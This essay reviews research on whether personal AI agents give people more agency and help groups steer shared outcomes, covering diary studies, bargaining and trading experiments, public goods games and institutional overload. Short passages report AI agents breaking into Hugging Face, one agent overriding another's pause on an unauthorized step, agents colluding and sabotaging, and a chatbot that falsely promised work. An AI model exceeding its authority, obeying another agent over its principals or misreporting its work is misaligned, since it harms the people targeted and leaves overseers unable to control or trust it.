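People who use AI every day often say it makes them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore, studied between April and July 2025. The participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed each of them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Google funded the study and employs several of its authors.

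One woman in Singapore credited AI with her rapid career growth and higher pay. The parent of an autistic boy felt better able to judge whether clinicians were worth listening to. Errors discouraged few people. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised to make her a presentation for investors, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much with the rest of her life.

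Optimists can cite this as evidence that people with an AI do better in their own affairs, which is a stronger claim than that the AI obeys them. But it is evidence of how people feel, not of how they fare, and the business owner was content with an AI that hadn't done what she asked. The researchers recruited daily users, which left out people who had tried AI and given up on it.

The participants whose lives were least stable tended to report the largest gains in perceived agency. One woman who had lost a parent and grown apart from her friends used a chatbot as trainer, nutritionist and "big sister". A young man who already felt in charge of his life reported no gain. Large average gains in a survey could therefore partly reflect how many respondents had nobody else to ask.

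The participants generally didn't feel that AI gave them more power over governments, the labour market or technology itself. "I can't stop it," a German actor said of AI's effects on society. Her statement would be true even if people could stop those effects together, just as no single voter can remove a government. Beacock and colleagues show that people can feel more capable without feeling that they have more say over society. To find out whether people have such a say, researchers would have to study what groups can do.

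### Who has an AI, and who else instructs it

The distributive claim also requires people to have an AI. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, about a tenth of humanity. That figure has probably grown since, and some other people use AI from other companies. But weekly users include people who direct an AI only in a modest way, such as by asking for a recipe once a week.

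People don't all have access to the same AI systems. Only OpenAI staff could use the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public. A developer's employees may therefore direct more capable systems than any customer can. It could still be true that every person directs an AI, but this gap matters to anyone whose interests conflict with the developer's.

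The supplier also sets the terms of use. Some of the people who depended most on Claude worried about message limits. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests GPT-6.2 Astra would refuse after finding that users could more easily trick it into breaking its rules. Refusals like these may protect everyone, since few people would want an AI to help their neighbour build a weapon, but they also mean that a user shares control of her AI with the supplier.

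Whoever deploys an AI can add their own instructions. In the fraction experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the AI each problem and its solution before participants typed anything. That was harmless, but an insurer could similarly instruct its assistant to discourage customers from making claims.

Other users also have some influence, because developers train models partly on human ratings. If most people rate flattery highly, a woman who wants blunt advice may get flattery instead. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers to test a scoring model of the kind developers use in training. Picking the answers it scored highest didn't much change how often answers were disempowering, so training with it wouldn't reliably solve the problem.

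An AI may also take instructions from other AIs. According to OpenAI, one agent paused during the July attack because it recognized that the next step was unauthorized. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

### From one person's AI to shared outcomes

The collective claim would be undecided even if no agent had exceeded its instructions, no conversation had distorted anyone's beliefs, people had solved as many fraction problems as ever after losing their AI, and everyone on Earth had the best model available. This is because the ten rulers' AIs obeyed them equally well with the treaty and without it.

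Poor results are more informative, because people act together through what each of them does. Suppose the ten rulers have agreed to keep military decisions in human hands, and each has told her AI to respect this. Suppose also that each AI has a 5% chance per year of exceeding its instructions, independently of the others. The chance that all ten behave for a year is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

The first breach would then come within about two and a half years on average, even though no ruler meant to cheat. If the other rulers can't tell a malfunction from a betrayal, and have promised to respond to any breach by handing over their own decisions, all ten still end up at −7.

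Damage to individuals' judgement could also affect shared outcomes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AIs may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams let the AI's values replace their own, a growing share of economically and culturally important work would stop reflecting human values. They haven't measured this, and the effect would depend on how many teams were affected and whether the distortions were all in the same direction.

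Some individual failures matter much less. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one, and that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. OpenAI lost track of its own agents in July, but Hugging Face disclosed their attack on the 16th, four days before OpenAI knew they were responsible. Independent investigators later examined what the agents had done, and a state took OpenAI to court. People outside OpenAI made up for some of what its staff had missed, though only after the agents had broken in.

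## Evidence about humanity's control of shared outcomes

Giving each person a loyal AI would help people control shared outcomes only if those AIs made it easier to reach agreements and keep them. Researchers have begun to test parts of that condition, mostly in small markets and games. A useful test has to measure outcomes for the whole group, because an agent can do well for the person it represents simply by taking more from everyone else.

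### Trading coloured chips

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips online in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, so some trades benefited both sides, but these were hard to find because nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accepted or declined.

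Each group played three games, and the same AI model offered a different kind of help in each. As an Advisor, it suggested a move, which the player could change. As a Coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a Delegate, it moved for the player, who couldn't overrule it. Players could also decline the AI's help on any turn.

The researchers had set the values, so they could calculate the largest total gain available to each group. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of that maximum on average. Access to the Delegate raised this share by 8.4 percentage points, while access to the Advisor or the Coach made no clear difference.

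This is some evidence, though not strong, that AI delegates can improve a joint result. If the Delegate had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for three comparisons. The groups without AI were also different people in a different study. The AI took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left people with the Advisor or the Coach less time to think but didn't hamper the Delegate.

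When players in games with the Delegate proposed trades themselves, those trades created more combined value for the two sides than the trades players proposed themselves in the other games. Zhu and colleagues think the delegates introduced better offers into the games, which helped everyone. Optimists need effects like this one because it helped people even on turns when their own AI did nothing.

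Still, the groups did best with the kind of AI that their members directed least. When asked which kind they would use again, 44% of participants chose the Advisor and only 19% the Delegate. One person who preferred the Advisor liked still having "full control".

Trading chips is also an easy problem for a group. A trade happens immediately and only if both sides accept it, so nobody has to keep a promise later. The ten rulers, by contrast, needed an agreement that each would have gained by breaking.

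In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested how people bargain when they think they can tell which opponents are AI. They analysed the choices of 2,234 people in a game where three players divide 12 points and any two can agree on a split that leaves the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although people made every decision. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less than the others. Telling people that the AI was acting on behalf of a human didn't clearly reduce the gap.

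An AI representative could therefore cost the person it represents money just because others know it is an AI. Most of that money seems to have gone to other players, since groups whose members were all labeled AI earned only about 5% less per person than groups whose members were all labeled human. The penalty might shrink if everybody had a representative, and matter most while only some people have one. But the participants all came from one online sample in the United States, and real AIs may bargain differently from people labeled as AI.

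### Better and worse agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted, and the agents then negotiated without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

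Anthropic also ran copies of the market that randomly assigned each employee a strong model or a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model charged $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A higher price helps the seller as much as it hurts the buyer, so these differences didn't improve the joint result.

The stronger model also completed about two more deals per person. The extra deals may have been a joint gain, because people usually trade only when both sides expect to benefit. But Anthropic didn't compare the agents with employees trading for themselves, so the experiment can't show that AI made the market better.

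People with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't notice. This supports Kulveit's fear that a cheap personal AI would lose to the better one a company could afford, and adds the worry that the loser might not find out. But the participants were volunteers trading with their colleagues, and a market with real adversaries could be harsher or make people more watchful.

Telling an agent how to bargain made little difference. Employees who asked for aggressive tactics didn't get significantly better prices after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. In a more controlled follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

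Imas and colleagues report contrary evidence in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). People wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf, and the results varied more than when people negotiated with one another. This suggests that the prompts carried over differences between their writers. How much a person's instructions affect the result may depend on how much she gets to say. If they have little effect, whoever chooses the model has more influence over the result than she does.

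In the book market, the agents traded well but had too little information about the people they traded for. After a five-minute chat with a person, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with that person's own ranking on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Views on taxes or defence are presumably harder to learn from a chat than taste in novels.

Small errors of this kind could spread. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that companies could use agents to bargain with suppliers who aren't worth a human negotiator's time. Any systematic mistake or improvement would then recur in every contract.

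### When a loyal agent should free-ride

Arms races are harder than trades because each party does best if the others show restraint and it does not. Economists study such problems with public goods games. For example, four people each have $20 and can put any of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each dollar in the pot returns 50 cents to every player, so the person who put it in loses 50 cents and the other three gain $1.50 between them. Each player ends with $40 if everyone gives everything, but with only $20 if nobody gives anything.

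A perfectly loyal agent told only to earn as much as possible for its principal in a single round would therefore give nothing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, "become free-riders" in public goods games. An AI representative that did this could be obeying its instructions rather than malfunctioning. If all four people's agents behaved this way, each principal would get half of what she could have had.

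Changing the rules can change the result even if the agents stay the same. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents gave about 60% of their $20 when contributions were visible and about 35% when they weren't. With the payoffs above, each player would end with $32 in the first case and $27 in the second. Inspections would help the ten states in a similar way.

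This result comes from only five simulated games of each kind, though, and researchers used the agents as stand-ins for people to predict human behaviour, not to act on anyone's behalf.

Optimists can point to an earlier study by Domingos and colleagues (2021), which Zhu and colleagues cite as evidence that delegating to agents can increase cooperation. The study used a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which everyone stands to lose unless the group contributes enough to avert a disaster. This game is much more like an arms race than chip trading is, but the study's agents predate today's language models.

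Agents can also fail to cooperate for reasons unrelated to their incentives. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. Agents work well together when one can use another like a tool, but they struggle with long-lived equals that have their own goals. Agents representing different people would be such equals. Anthropic also warns, much as Großmann does, that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into unwanted overall outcomes.

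### Finding out what people agree on

AI might also help people act together by showing them what they already agree on. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues published an experiment with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It collects people's opinions, drafts several statements for the group, predicts how each person would rate each draft, and uses the predictions to choose one.

Zhu and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people can find an AI-mediated consensus clearer and less biased. They also cite a 2025 study by Kobiella and colleagues, in which AI moderation could make negotiations seem fairer and more efficient.

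These findings concern how people perceive outcomes, and Project Deal shows that perceptions can miss differences in the outcomes themselves. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither side, employees rated deals by the stronger model 4.05 on average and deals by the weaker model 4.06, even though the prices differed.

Revel and Pénigaud think that few of these tools ask people to reflect on their opinions. In a deliberative poll, by contrast, a representative sample answers questions, studies the issue, discusses it in small groups and then answers again. Revel and Pénigaud propose an AI that would similarly question people about their views, then summarize where the group agrees and where it can't. They see such summaries as compasses that suggest a direction, and warn against using them to make binding decisions. If a government treated a summary as the people's verdict, it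 would be acting on a decision the people hadn't made.

Mediation helps most when people agree without knowing it, so a tool like this wouldn't help everyone in the earlier examples. The five committee members choosing between a clinic, a school and a park might come to understand one another better, but unless some of them changed their minds, none of the three options would beat both of the others in a vote. The ten rulers already knew that they all preferred 0 to −7, but they had no way to make one another keep an agreement.

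### Institutions with too much to read

People steer shared outcomes largely through institutions such as courts, agencies and parliaments. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, argue that AI could weaken these institutions even if every AI did what its user wanted and every use was acceptable on its own. They describe governing as a loop in which people send in votes, complaints and comments, officials process them, and the results go back to the public, who can object. AI can break the loop by speeding up one part of it much more than the others.

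The flood of public comments that Großmann describes is an example. Imagine an agency that can read 1,000 comments a month and chooses at random if more arrive. At first, 1,000 citizens send one comment each, and the agency reads them all. Then Ahmed uses an AI to write ten honest, well-argued comments, and the agency reads nearly all of them. The others do the same. The agency receives 10,000 comments and reads one in ten, so each person has one comment read on average, as before. But a neighbour who still wrote a single comment by hand would have only a 10% chance of having it read.

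In practice, everyone could be worse off, because staff also have to deal with the backlog of requests. After the 2020 election in the United States, activists flooded local election offices with requests for public records. Offices such as Maricopa County's, in Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. The activists didn't need AI to do this, so the episode shows only how little spare capacity such offices have.

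An agency could use AI to sort the comments it receives, but a biased filter would silence some people, and extra forms or fees would favour people with time and money. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a later draft of the argument, adds that even an agency that checks that a real person sent each comment may be unable to tell who cares most, because a long, careful letter is no longer a sign of effort.

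People may also think less independently if they all consult the same few models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues refer to Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 follow the advice of the same AI, the majority will be right only as often as the AI is. An AI that was right 90% of the time would therefore make each voter more accurate but lower the majority's accuracy from about 98% to 90%.

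Better alignment wouldn't reduce the number of comments, and it might make opinions more alike, since training a model to be safe and helpful tends to narrow the range of its answers. But this position paper argues that institutions are at risk without measuring how they are coping. Voters have never been fully independent either, because they read the same newspapers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also consider the view that societies will adapt to AI as they did to the printing press. They reply that institutions may have only years to make changes that used to take decades. Even if they are right, institutions won't necessarily fail, because agencies can also use AI to adapt faster.

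### Measures of leverage

Another danger in the later draft is that AI will do so much of people's work that citizens lose several kinds of leverage at once. Employment figures are relevant because young people have less to bargain with if companies stop hiring them for work that AI can do. A fall in hiring can have other causes, such as high interest rates, so researchers have to compare hiring for jobs that AI can do with hiring for jobs that it can't.

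Even a fall in employment that AI clearly caused would show only that people had lost leverage, the ability to withhold something others need. It wouldn't show whether they could still steer events. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of all junior jobs in two countries. In one, parliament taxes the AI companies, pays for retraining, and changes the scheme when voters complain. In the other, parliament tries the same, but the companies move abroad and the scheme runs out of money. Both countries lose the same share of jobs, but only the first is steering what happens next.

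Concentration among AI suppliers gives them leverage. If three companies supply most of the language models that businesses use, as the estimate that Chin and colleagues cite suggests, each could disrupt a large part of the economy by cutting off its customers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this with SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payments. A state can pressure other countries by threatening to exclude them from the network.

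Most countries can't train the most advanced models, so they depend on others for chips, data centres or the models themselves. Unlike a payment network, an AI supplier also decides what its model will refuse to do and how the model discusses sensitive policies, and a government that relies on the model imports those decisions.

Concentration shows who could exert pressure, but not whether they have. A government can limit its dependence by running several companies' models side by side so that it can switch between them, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend. Concentration might also make it easier to steer AI collectively, because a state can regulate a few companies more easily than thousands. This would help only people whose government had power over those companies and answered to its voters.

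### Pauses, laws and treaties

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that was one company's decision about one model, and OpenAI soon released a successor. Such a delay does not mean that humanity has slowed AI down, because its effect on the world depends on what the company's rivals do.

Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest rival, both advance at the same speed, and the leader pauses for three months. The rival catches up after two months and keeps advancing, so the pause delays the world's most advanced AI by only two months. In general, when only the leader pauses, the delay is the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. If every company paused for three months, the delay would be three months.

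A joint pause would therefore be stronger evidence, but it might show only that some people were in control, because a few dozen executives could have decided on it. If the pause was voluntary, any of them could end it, and the public couldn't stop them. Talks between two governments might lead to stronger evidence, since governments can make rules for companies. But talks are not yet an agreement, and people in other countries would have no part in them. In the ozone case, by contrast, many governments agreed to limits and later tightened them.

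Governments have made some shared rules for AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, and a voluntary AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI as the first binding international treaty to link AI governance explicitly to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

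The Act and the convention are better evidence of collective steering than any company's pause, because many governments took part and most of them answer to voters. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think all these frameworks deal mainly with harm to individuals and with specific uses of AI. An inspector could confirm that every AI system in a country met the rules without learning that its courts had more AI-written claims than they could handle.

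AI may overload the agencies, courts and parliaments that decide what counts as safe AI and hold developers to that standard. A country could therefore lose some of its ability to make better rules and steer AI before it had used that ability much.

### Counting coalitions in real institutions

Moon and Boudreaux's metrics address the collective claim more directly than employment or market shares do, because they concern who can settle a decision. Existing tests of AI assess what a system can do and whether it is safe and aligned, but not how it changes human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux present the metrics as a proposal and suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the composition of decisive coalitions as one measure of AI risk.

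Researchers would need to collect quite ordinary records. Take a city office that allocates flats, where an application succeeds if a caseworker and the AI both approve it, or if the manager approves it alone. The minimal coalitions for approving an application are

{caseworker, AI} and {manager}.

Then the manager retires, and the city saves money by not replacing her. The caseworker and the AI are now the only coalition that can approve an application, so no human can approve one without the AI. A survey of the city's AI systems would show no change, because the AI and its powers are the same as before. To detect the loss, researchers would have to compare the office's rules and staff lists from year to year, and do the same for many other offices.

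They would also have to find out whether the rules describe what happens in practice. The manager may have had the power to approve applications but never seen the ones the AI rejected. They could check this in a log of the options the AI removed. Switching the AI off for a week would show whether the staff could still do the work.

Godazgar and colleagues collected such data on a small scale in the three-player bargaining game, recording who joined each final agreement and what each player received. In mixed groups, players with the human label joined the agreement in 88.2% of rounds and players with the AI label in 83.5%. Counting only who joined would therefore have shown a slight disadvantage for players with the AI label. But being left out more often accounted for only 29% of their gap in earnings, and the other 71% came from worse terms in the agreements they did join.

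People could suffer a similar loss as AI takes on a larger role in institutions. They might remain part of every decisive coalition but get less of what they want from each decision. Detecting this would require data on what people got as well as whether they took part.
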